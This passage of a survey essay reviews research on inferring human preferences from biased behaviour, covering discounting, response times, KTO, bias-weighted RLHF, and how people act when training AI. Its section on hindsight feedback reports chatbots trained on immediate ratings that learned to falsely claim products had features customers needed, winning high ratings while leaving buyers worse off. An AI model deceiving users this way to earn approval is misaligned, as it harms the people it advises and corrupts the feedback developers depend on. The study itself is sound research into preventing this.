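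These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that discounting can leave the best plan undetermined, because the observers started with different information. Skalse and Abate allowed almost any reward function, while Chan and colleagues gave the observer a short list that included the true one. Knowing the bias helps an observer choose from a short list, but it can't determine the best plan when there are too many candidates.

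The benefit also disappears if the observer gets the bias wrong. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid, a myopic person headed for a small nearby reward because a larger one was beyond her planning horizon. The observer assumed she had compared the two, and inferred that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

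The observer didn't need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases it did better when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than when it used the Boltzmann-rational model. It even did better when it mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor. This is encouraging for a designer who knows that people discount the future but not how steeply. But each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have many at once.

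### How accurate the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, began by proving that a nearly correct behavioural model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function. For any assumed model and any set of observations in a task with a continuous range of actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one.

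In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter θ determines whether she likes low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). She chooses 1, so the algorithm infers that θ is near 1. But people with θ near 0 might have an odd attraction to a tiny region around 1. If the region is small enough, the attraction barely changes their overall behaviour, yet it makes her choice far more likely to have come from someone with θ near 0. The example is contrived, because the attraction has to lie exactly where the algorithm happened to observe her.

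Hong and colleagues then proved a more hopeful result that excludes such quirks:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

The divergence is 0 if the model gives exactly the right probabilities and grows as they become less accurate. The constant c is larger when the probabilities respond more sharply to changes in the reward. The result requires log-concavity, which roughly means that as a reward increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, because moving up is best when the reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

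A myopic person is modelled as using a lower discount factor than the algorithm assumes. The divergence is then at most 2 × A × R × |γ − γ′|/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)), where A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ and γ′ are the two discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this limit is about 167. By comparison, the divergence between someone who chooses an option 73% of the time and someone who chooses it 27% of the time is only 0.46. The error disappears as the model becomes exact, but the limit is too loose for a designer to work out how accurate the model needs to be.

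In simulations the errors were much smaller. Myopic agents chose between a distant goal and a nearer, less valuable stopping point, and the algorithm had to infer the value of the goal. Small differences between the model and the agent led to small errors in the inferred value. Skalse and Abate's later result, that even a slightly wrong γ leaves no useful guarantee, depends on large gains and losses that nearly cancel out. These could not arise in Hong and colleagues' simulations because the algorithm had to infer only one number. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that a wrong discount factor does less damage when the designer already knows most of the reward function.

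Hong and colleagues also collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from their flights. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to copy the players, then mixed the copy with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions and used each mixture as the algorithm's behavioural model. The more closely the model resembled the players, the smaller the error in the inferred position. This test was easier than modelling real people, because the copy also stood in for the players' true behaviour. The researchers could therefore make the model exactly right, whereas a designer modelling real people doesn't have an exact description of their behaviour to match.

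They also simulated beginners by stopping an agent's training early, and again found that small errors in the model did little harm. But each simulated beginner's skill stayed fixed, so these simulations don't cover people who improve while the algorithm is learning from their behavior.

### Limited foresight in real people

In recent tests with real people, researchers have mostly measured how well an algorithm predicts behaviour, because they can't check the inferred rewards directly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard algorithm assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies that shared one reward function but added up rewards over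 different numbers of steps. A second network set each policy's weight in each situation.

When the algorithm assumed limited foresight, the action it rated most likely matched the person's 65% of the time on new road crossings, up from 55% for the standard algorithm. On the highway, the match rate rose from 63% to 72%. At the crossings, assuming a single short horizon raised the rate to 61%, and letting the horizon vary with the situation raised it to 65%.

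It's less clear that the algorithm learned more about what people wanted. Its rewards had an average correlation of 0.75 with the standard algorithm's at the crossings and 0.86 on the highway. Separate training runs of the new algorithm agreed only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Adding limited foresight therefore changed the predicted behaviour much more than the inferred rewards. A network that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted those actions better than either algorithm, scoring 69% at the crossings and 79% on the highway.

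The results also count against fixing one planning horizon for everybody. Near a vehicle, the algorithm gave more weight to short horizons at the crossings but to longer ones on the highway. Its estimates of foresight correlated somewhat with questionnaire scores for anxiety and impulsivity, but the correlation with anxiety was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for performance. On the highway, the measure of how foresight changed near a vehicle also varied a lot between training runs. At present, these estimates are more useful for predicting a person's driving than for identifying a stable trait that a designer could apply to their other decisions.

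### Adding response times to choices

Collecting more than choices can also improve inference. Since 2025, several papers have proposed using the time people take to decide, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Most of these papers rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for two options builds up until it reaches a threshold.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a simple version. The evidence starts at 0 and changes randomly, with a steady drift v equal to how much more the person values option A than option B. She chooses A if the evidence reaches ½ and B if it reaches −½. The probability that she chooses A is then 1/(1 + exp(−v)), the same formula that RLHF uses for comparisons. Her average decision time is tanh(v/2)/(2v), which falls as the preference gets stronger. Combining the two gives

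v = (probability of A − probability of B)/(2 × average time).

Response times help most when choices are nearly unanimous. Someone with a v of 5 chooses A 99.3% of the time, and someone with a v of 6 chooses it 99.8% of the time. Telling them apart by their choices alone would take hundreds of choices, but under this model the second person decides about 16% faster.

Response times can also help when raters disagree. Suppose three raters slightly prefer answer A, each with a v of 1, and a fourth strongly prefers B, with a v of −5. On average they choose A 55% of the time, so a reward model trained only on their choices would score A higher. But the average v is −0.5, which favours B. Decision times reveal the fourth rater's strong preference, because on average she takes less than half as long as the others. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to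 estimate this average v from choices and times even when nobody records which rater made which choice.

The theoretical results on learning from response times are encouraging. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a model given only a new person's choices can't always adapt to her rewards, and argues that response times remove this obstacle. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), the estimation error falls in proportion to 1/n for n observations under the drift-diffusion model. The method in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) keeps small mistakes in the model of response times from biasing the learned rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that response times reflect strength of preference, including experiments in which people used them to judge how strongly others preferred something,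 some of them in bargaining games.

Still, a slow answer can mean that someone reads slowly, is distracted or finds the question confusing. Comparing raters is especially risky, because a habitually fast rater would seem to have stronger preferences than a careful one. Response times also don't separate biases from values. At the door of the doughnut shop, the naive agent's discounted values are 10 for the doughnut and 6.7 for the café, so its drift would favour the doughnut by 3.3, although without discounting it values the café twice as much. A quick choice would reflect the strength of the temptation, and an algorithm that treated this as the agent's value would become more confident in the wrong answer.

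### Adding what people say

People can also describe their preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI model that would choose on their behalf. The participants later made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of these when given a person's earlier choices, 71% when given the person's instructions, and 65% when given no information about the person.

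Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the written instructions. The main problem with the instructions seems to have been how people wrote them, since instructions that Claude wrote from a person's past choices predicted 73% of that person's new choices. Past choices worked better for 46% of people and written instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% of people correctly judged which method would be more accurate for them, not significantly more than if they had guessed.

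The gap was wider for people whose choices broke the standard theory of decisions under risk. For example, someone might prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Under the standard theory, dividing both probabilities by four shouldn't change their preference. Each such pattern lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and of those from past choices by 2.6.

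Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model with random error to each person's earlier choices. It correctly predicted 75% of their new choices, about as many as Claude did. A model that allows for the lottery pattern, a well-known bias, predicted about as well.

Because the score depends on later choices, it doesn't measure whether an instruction is a better guide to what someone values. A person might write "always take the lottery with the higher average payment" and then be tempted into choosing a guaranteed prize in the next round. The researchers would count her instruction as a failed prediction, even if it described the policy she wanted the AI to follow. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices differ, and they leave present bias to future work.

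Other recent studies compare more kinds of evidence from the same person. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) combines 424 experiments in which people both chose between a safer and a riskier lottery and gave a valuation that implied a preference between them. This lets researchers compare the share of people who chose the safer lottery with the share whose valuations favoured it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each, that add written feedback to choices. They test both whether the algorithm recovers participants' preferences and whether participants endorse the preferences it infers. Asking people whether they endorse the inferred preferences could expose a bias they would disown, which checking those preferences against later choices can't do if the choices share the bias.

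A system that receives both a person's choices and her statements needs a way to weigh them when they disagree. Ellis and Huang gave AI models a person's past choices and her instructions. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from how the two companies train their models. If so, training partly determined how much weight the models gave a person's statements relative to her behaviour, without any input from the participants.

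## Language models trained with human biases built in

Developers who train language models on human judgements also have to decide how to model people's errors. Standard RLHF treats those errors as random. Some researchers have tried replacing this assumption with a theory of how people value gains and losses, or giving less weight to judgements that look biased. Others have changed the feedback itself by asking people to judge an answer only after seeing its consequences.

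### The assumption in standard training

With the rationality parameter β written out, the formula that standard RLHF uses for raters' choices is

probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is an answer's score. Researchers call this the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. If A scores 2 points higher than B, halving β from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance that a rater prefers A from 88% to 73%.

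Developers usually fix β at one value for every rater and comparison. Suppose three out of four raters prefer a wrong answer because they share a bias. With β at 1, the scores that best fit their choices put the wrong answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. Lowering β to 0.5 treats the raters as less reliable, but the wrong answer still leads, now by about 2.2 points.

Comparisons also don't show whether an answer is good. Only the difference in scores matters, so a choice between two excellent answers can look like a choice between two terrible ones.

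### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed training on single answers that people have marked as good or bad. They named their method Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z₀, such as what they already have:

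- a gain is worth (z − z₀)^0.88
- a loss is worth −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88

The numbers are medians from gambling experiments that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, and individuals vary. By this formula, gaining $100 is worth 57.5 and losing $100 is worth −129.5. Someone with these values would refuse a coin toss to win or lose $100 unless the prize were raised to about $251. This extra weight on losses is called loss aversion. Like discounting, it is a regularity that a designer might fix in advance.

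To apply the idea to text, KTO needs something to play the part of money. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the reward r, which is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, r is about 3.
2. Find the reference point z₀, which is the average r of the answers the model would now give. Sampling those answers is slow, so KTO pairs each query with an answer to a different query, averages r over the pairs, and uses 0 if the average is negative.
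3. Find the value of the answer. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), a good answer is worth λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) and a bad one λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)). The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the 2.25, and β now sets how quickly the value levels off.
4. Subtract the value from the answer's weight, λ_D or λ_U, to get its loss. Training reduces the average loss.

If both weights are 1, β is 0.1, r is 3 and z₀ is 1, a good answer has a value of σ(0.2), or 0.55, and a loss of 0.45. Training can lower the loss by making the answer more likely. But if a crude change also alters the likelihood of many other answers, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly falls. The model therefore has to learn what is specific to good answers.

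Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that uses the Bradley-Terry formula to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They split each comparison into one good and one bad answer for KTO. On models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO did about as well as DPO or better, with GPT-4 as the judge. Even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers, so that bad answers far outnumbered good ones, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO beat one trained with DPO on the full set.

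Another test used only one answer per query, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. This shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better than DPO, because each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points.

### Whether KTO's success is evidence about human values

KTO's success could mean that loss aversion is part of what people value, that the method suits the kind of feedback people give, or only that its loss function has a useful shape. Ethayarajh and colleagues varied the parts of the method separately, which helps distinguish these explanations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from one model trained on the same feedback in different ways.

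| Training method | School maths problems | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, bad answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The version with the best scores gives good and bad answers equal weight, so it has no loss aversion. The version closest to Kahneman and Tversky's 2.25, in which bad answers count double, did much worse on both tests, though slightly better on a coding test. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as bad ones. If there are ten bad answers for every good one, each good answer therefore gets at least ten times the weight of a bad one. They expect giving bad answers more total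 weight to work better for tasks such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad answers matters more. In practice, the weights depend on the task and the mix of data rather than on how much people dislike losses.

DPO is the more loss-averse of the two methods. On its curve, moving one unit below the reference point lowers the value by 0.62, while moving one unit above it raises the value by only 0.38. This asymmetry comes from taking the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability and was not designed to represent human psychology.

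The shape of KTO's curve seems to matter more than loss aversion. The curve is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides, so answers far from that point have little effect on training. If β(r − z₀) is −5 for an answer marked good, the KTO update has about 3% of its maximum strength, whereas the DPO update would have 99% for a comparison equally far out. This helps if the answer was marked good by mistake, but the model also learns little from answers that are good but hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better when feedback is clean and consistent, which suggests that KTO succeeds partly because feedback is noisy. They also acknowledge that people almost certainly don't judge text by the same value function they use for monetary gambles.

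Later work also favours the useful-shape explanation. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added another part of prospect theory, the tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, such as treating a 20% chance of the top prize as if it were 30%. They modified existing training methods by frequently replacing the original model in the reward calculation with a recent version of the model in training, and by limiting how much the probability ratio for any one word or word fragment could affect training. They prove that a similar limit, which earlier researchers introduced to keep training stable, is a special case of sampling text according to distorted probabilities.

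With these changes, a model that learned to follow instructions from a fixed set of other models' answers did as well as one that learned from fresh answers of its own. Most of the improvement came from updating the comparison model rather than from the limit that represents distorted probabilities. The changes also helped with mathematics, where a program checks the answers. A small model that generated new practice answers 64 times less often still solved 59% of test problems, as it did with standard training. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception could matter even here, because the model reasons in human language. A simpler explanation is that the changes make training more stable whatever the source of the feedback.

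Models can also learn from good and bad marks without prospect theory. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) trains the model as a classifier that separates thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down answers. It proves that reducing the classifier's error also reduces an upper limit on DPO's loss, and reports better results on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data with two base models. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a simple two-way classifier, KTO itself reduces to a variant of logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

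Even in people, apparent loss aversion may be neither a value nor a bias. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) proves that an agent that weighs gains and losses equally can look loss-averse when one bad outcome would end all its future opportunities. Suppose a trader with $100 can toss a coin to win $110 or lose everything, and that staying in business is worth another $50 to her. Losing would cost her $150, more than the $110 she could win, so she refuses. An observer who overlooked the $50 would conclude that she weighs losses more than gains.

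None of this shows whether loss aversion in training makes a model loss-averse in its own decisions. KTO's weights control how strongly training discourages bad answers, not how the model treats money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), existing models' choices between gambles imply a loss weight of 0.88 to 1.585, compared with about 2 for people. To test the effect of training directly, researchers could train copies of one model with different weights and then offer them the same gambles.

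### Adding preferences after training

If people differ in how much they dislike losses, a developer may do better to leave loss aversion out of training and apply it later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares the two approaches for a system that makes predictions. Suppose an AI adviser estimates the probability that a laptop will suit a buyer. If a bad purchase is 2.25 times as bad for her as missing a good one, the adviser should recommend the laptop when the probability is above 2.25/3.25, or 69%. For a buyer who minds both mistakes equally, the threshold is 50%. An adviser that has learned accurate probabilities can serve both buyers by applying a different threshold for each.

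A developer could instead build the first buyer's costs into training. Gans argues that this changes what the adviser learns as well as what it recommends. Training methods usually penalise complex models, which pulls predictions towards the middle. A laptop with a 60% chance of suiting the buyer and one with an 80% chance might then get almost the same score, and no later threshold could separate them.

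He proves that, under certain conditions, training without preferences is at least as good for every later decision. The conditions can fail for some common ways of weighting errors. The result also assumes that people can turn probabilities into good decisions, and when they find this difficult, building the preference in may serve them better. Gans reaches a similar conclusion about RLHF, finding that it helps when the objective is stable and the reward is accurate, but does harm when users' objectives vary. The argument is theoretical, but it also applies to discounting, because patience varies so much within every country. A model could learn what each choice would lead to and when, then apply each user's patience.

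### Giving biased comparisons less weight

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO favours whichever answer most raters prefer, at least when good and bad answers have equal weight. This helps when raters make random mistakes, but not when most of them share a bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared biases by letting β in the Bradley-Terry formula vary between comparisons.

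They use the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the new method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a rater's preference reflects such a bias. Then

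β = 1/(1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A comparison with a D of 0.2 therefore has a β of 0.998, and one with a D of 0.6 has a β of 0.002. At 0.002, the formula treats the rater as if she had tossed a coin, so training learns almost nothing from her choice.

The judge bases β on both the question and the answer the rater chose. A statistician who gets the Linda question right therefore keeps a high β, even though the question misleads most people. On a small dataset of 205 questions, the trained model answered correctly 55% of the time when β depended on both, but only 9% of the time when it depended on the question alone.

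The main experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, and no human raters. For each question, Horter and colleagues created three comparisons that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. When β varied between comparisons, Mistral chose the correct answer to new questions 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. When β was the same for every comparison, whether 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, it chose the correct answer less than 2% of the time. This failure follows from the formula, since no fixed β can reverse a three-to-one majority. With the values above, a varying β reverses it because the three biased comparisons together have a weight of about 0.007, while the correct one has a weight of 0.998.

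The method still helped when biased comparisons outnumbered the others five to one. At that ratio, Mistral chose correctly 53.5% of the time. With another base model, accuracy rose from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. On the small dataset, the method did far better than using a fixed β, but its gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant because there were only 21 test questions.

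The results depend heavily on how well the judge detects bias. In the main experiment, the judge, another version of Mistral, picked out the more biased of two answers 82% of the time. It reached that level after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases it systematically got wrong, and reversed its verdicts on them. For the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, the method raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

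A low β is also an odd way to describe a biased rater, because it implies random errors, while a biased rater errs in a predictable direction. Evans and colleagues could learn from an agent's lapses because they modelled the bias behind them. Horter and colleagues' method doesn't need an exact model of each bias, but it learns almost nothing from biased choices. If every rater gave the biased answer to some kind of question, the method would have almost no evidence about the correct answer.

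Extending the method to discounting or self-regard would be harder, because logic doesn't supply a correct answer as it does for the Linda question. If a rater prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, the judge would need a normative assumption about whether her impatience is a mistake. If the judge counted impatience as a bias, training would ignore almost every impatient choice, and the resulting model would seem to have learned patience from people. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where psychologists have long found people to be less rational. That defence is weaker for impatience, since experiments don't establish how much of it is an error.

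### Feedback after the consequences

Raters can also mislead a model by judging its advice before they know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot can see the details of the three products. If the customer rates the chatbot right after the conversation, falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution can earn it a high score.

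Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. A language model simulates the customer's decision and its consequences, and the rater sees this outcome before judging the conversation. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot's claims don't affect it, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes.

For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons from a large language model that played both customer and rater. They measured the customer's true benefit as −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true benefit fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and the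 benefit was 0.18. When the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes, the benefit was 0.12.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who chose among imaginary products. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
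| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The results come from a narrow task with hidden facts and a clear measure of success, and most real requests have neither.

Immediate feedback resembles extreme discounting, because both leave later consequences out of the rating. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case where the rater sees zero steps ahead. If she sees N steps, the steps she misses can change the comparison by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards per step, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, that is 9 times the range when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20, and 0.05 when N is 50.

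But the customers in this study were misinformed rather than impatient. In Liang and colleagues' definitions, foresight and hindsight use the same discount factor and differ only in whose beliefs about the world they use. Participants also learned the outcome in the same session, which left almost no time for discounting to matter. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 therefore reflects new information. Most participants would presumably not have bought the television if they had known the truth about it beforehand.

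People who discount the future can regret a choice even if they had no false beliefs when they made it. Suppose a language model recommends a purchase that gives someone 60 units of enjoyment today but takes away 100 in a month, and she gives the later loss half its weight. She values the purchase at 60 − 50 = 10, so she buys and rates the advice highly. She already knows what will happen, so showing her the outcome in advance would change nothing. If she rated the advice a month later and gave both effects full weight, she would value it at 60 − 100 = −40. A developer who waited a month for ratings would therefore be treating her impatience as a bias, perhaps without meaning to. The developer could measure how much of a change in ratings came from impatience and how much from missing information by telling some buyers the outcome before they decided.

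## Experiments on people whose behaviour has been trained

People's choices can mislead an observer even without temptation or false belief, because people keep doing things they learned to do for reasons that no longer apply. Suppose a father drives to work along the road past his daughter's nursery. When she moves to a school across town, he keeps taking the nursery road, although another road is now five minutes quicker.

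Suppose an algorithm starts watching him now and assumes Boltzmann rationality. If he takes the nursery road on 95% of days and β is 1, the algorithm will wrongly infer that he values that road more than the quicker one by ln 19, or about 2.9. Watching him for longer will only make it more confident. A better behavioural model would include a habit term h, so that the 2.9 is the sum of h and the real difference in value. If the quicker road is better by 1, then h is 3.9. But the algorithm can learn only the sum from his ordinary mornings, just as it can learn only the sum of concern and social pressure from gifts made in public.

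Psychologists separate habits from aims by changing what an action leads to. In the standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds it until it is full. If the rat presses only to get food, it stops. If it has formed a habit, it carries on. Longer training makes rats more likely to carry on, but it's less clear that the same happens in people. Everyday life rarely provides such a clean test. Roadworks might force the father onto the quicker road for a month, and if he then stayed with it, the algorithm would have some reason to think the old route had been a habit. (He might also just have acquired a new one.)

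### Playing a game to train an AI

Collecting data for an AI can change the behaviour of the people who provide it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people online to play the ultimatum game as the player who accepts or rejects the offer. Each participant answered 24 offers, ranging from $1 to $6 out of $10. Half came from a partner labelled as an AI and half from one labelled as a person. The labels made no detectable difference to the answers.

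The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. The control group heard nothing about training. Each participant received a bonus of 5% of her winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost her at most 15 cents.

In the first experiment, with 213 people, those training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3). The test statistics imply a fairly small gap between the groups, about 0.36 standard deviations. The groups did not detectably differ on offers of $4 to $6.

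These participants may have rejected unfair offers only to get better ones for themselves later. The second experiment therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected unfair offers more often than the control group, by about 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 for people who expected to meet the AI themselves. TRIADS, the data science institute at Washington University in St. Louis that helped fund the work, reports similar results when participants believed that nobody in the study would meet the AI. So hope of a later payoff can't be the main explanation.

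An algorithm that estimated self-regard from these rejections could badly misjudge the participants. Under the simple formula, with a weight of w on the other person's gain, accepting $2 when the proposer keeps $8 is worth 2 + 8w, and rejecting it is worth 0. A participant who rejects the offer must have a w below −0.25, which means she would pay to make a stranger worse off. Someone who gave up $2 so that an AI would treat strangers fairly would look spiteful. If the designer had fixed w between 0 and 1, the algorithm could only treat the rejection as a random error.

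Even under the inequality formula, the estimate depends on whether the person thinks she is training an AI. An offer of $x out of $10 that leaves her behind is worth x − a × (10 − 2x) to her, where a is how much she minds being behind. If she normally accepts $2 but not $1, her a is between 0.13 and 0.33. If she rejects anything below $3 while training an AI, the estimate rises to between 0.33 and 0.75. An assistant that used the higher estimate would refuse $2 offers that she would normally take.

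Treiman and colleagues correctly treat the change as a departure from people's baseline preferences, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. A person who knows she is training an AI may be choosing how she wants an AI to behave, and a value learner might reasonably learn from that choice instead of from how she plays when nothing depends on it. The designer has to decide which to use.

The results look different in dictator games, which remove punishment. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, asked dictators to make 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with a partner. An algorithm used these choices to predict the dictator's choice in a 31st round, and its prediction determined further payments to both players. In some versions, the same choices also helped train the algorithm to decide for a later pair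 of participants, and the first pair earned extra money if the later pair did well.

Telling dictators about these later effects did not make them more generous. They became more generous only when there was also a 50% chance that the two players' shares of the extra money would switch, so a dictator could receive the share she had taught the algorithm to give her partner.

Self-interest explains part of this. Suppose one option gives the dictator €9 and her partner €3, and another gives them €7 and €6. A dictator who is sure to keep her own share earns €2 more from the first option. If a coin toss decides who gets which share, she can expect €6 from the first option and €6.50 from the second. Klockmann and colleagues found a larger change than such calculations could explain, and suggest that uncertainty about their own position helps people look beyond their immediate interests. Either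 way, a w estimated from these choices would be too high for someone who knows she will keep the dictator's share.

The two research groups also made different comparisons. All of Klockmann and colleagues' dictators knew that they were training an algorithm, and the versions of the experiment differed only in what the algorithm would later do. The experiment therefore didn't test whether simply training an algorithm made all of them more generous, as the ultimatum-game results might suggest.

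### Whether the change becomes a habit

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), the same researchers report five ultimatum-game studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. They again found that people changed their behaviour to teach an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. They then invited participants to play again and told them that this time their choices would not train an AI. People who had trained one before kept to their changed behaviour and went on rejecting unfair offers.

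Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become habitual. This is possible, but a single earlier session is little practice by the standards of habit research. Participants may instead have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have persuaded them that low offers deserve refusal, in which case their values had changed. Kool himself suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the task may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "could just be taking the easy way out".

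A value learner should include the rejections in the inferred objective if the participants had changed their minds, but not if they were rejecting offers out of habit. Both explanations predict that people will go on rejecting low offers, so observing that they did doesn't show which is right.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined whether people think through the effects of what they teach an AI. In its three experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make in a later session. The selfish strategy was to accept every offer, because someone who accepted $2 got the money and also taught the AI to accept low offers that she might make later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

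The result counts against the idea that people were acting strategically for later gains, but it doesn't fully establish that they were acting on intuition. A participant who thought carefully and decided that an AI ought to stand up to unfair proposers would have rejected the same offers.

In ordinary products, people learn from a consent form, if they read it, that they are training an AI. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) gave some participants the chance to agree to AI training and to read how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation did not hold people's attention longer than a brief one, and it changed their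 behaviour about as much.

Participants in the first of these experiments chose whether to read, so those who already cared more about fairness may have been more likely to do so. Either way, the data would come from two groups that behave differently. Suppose 20% of users read the notice and reject $2 offers 70% of the time, while the rest reject them 50% of the time. The pooled rate is 54%, and an algorithm that fitted one level of inequality aversion to it would describe neither group. A developer could record who had opened the notice and estimate the groups separately, but would still have to decide which group to learn from.

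### Teaching people to refuse an unfair advantage

People can also learn a preference by acting on behalf of someone who has it. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people in the United States. In the first phase, participants played the ultimatum game for themselves, responding to offers of about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 cents out of a dollar.

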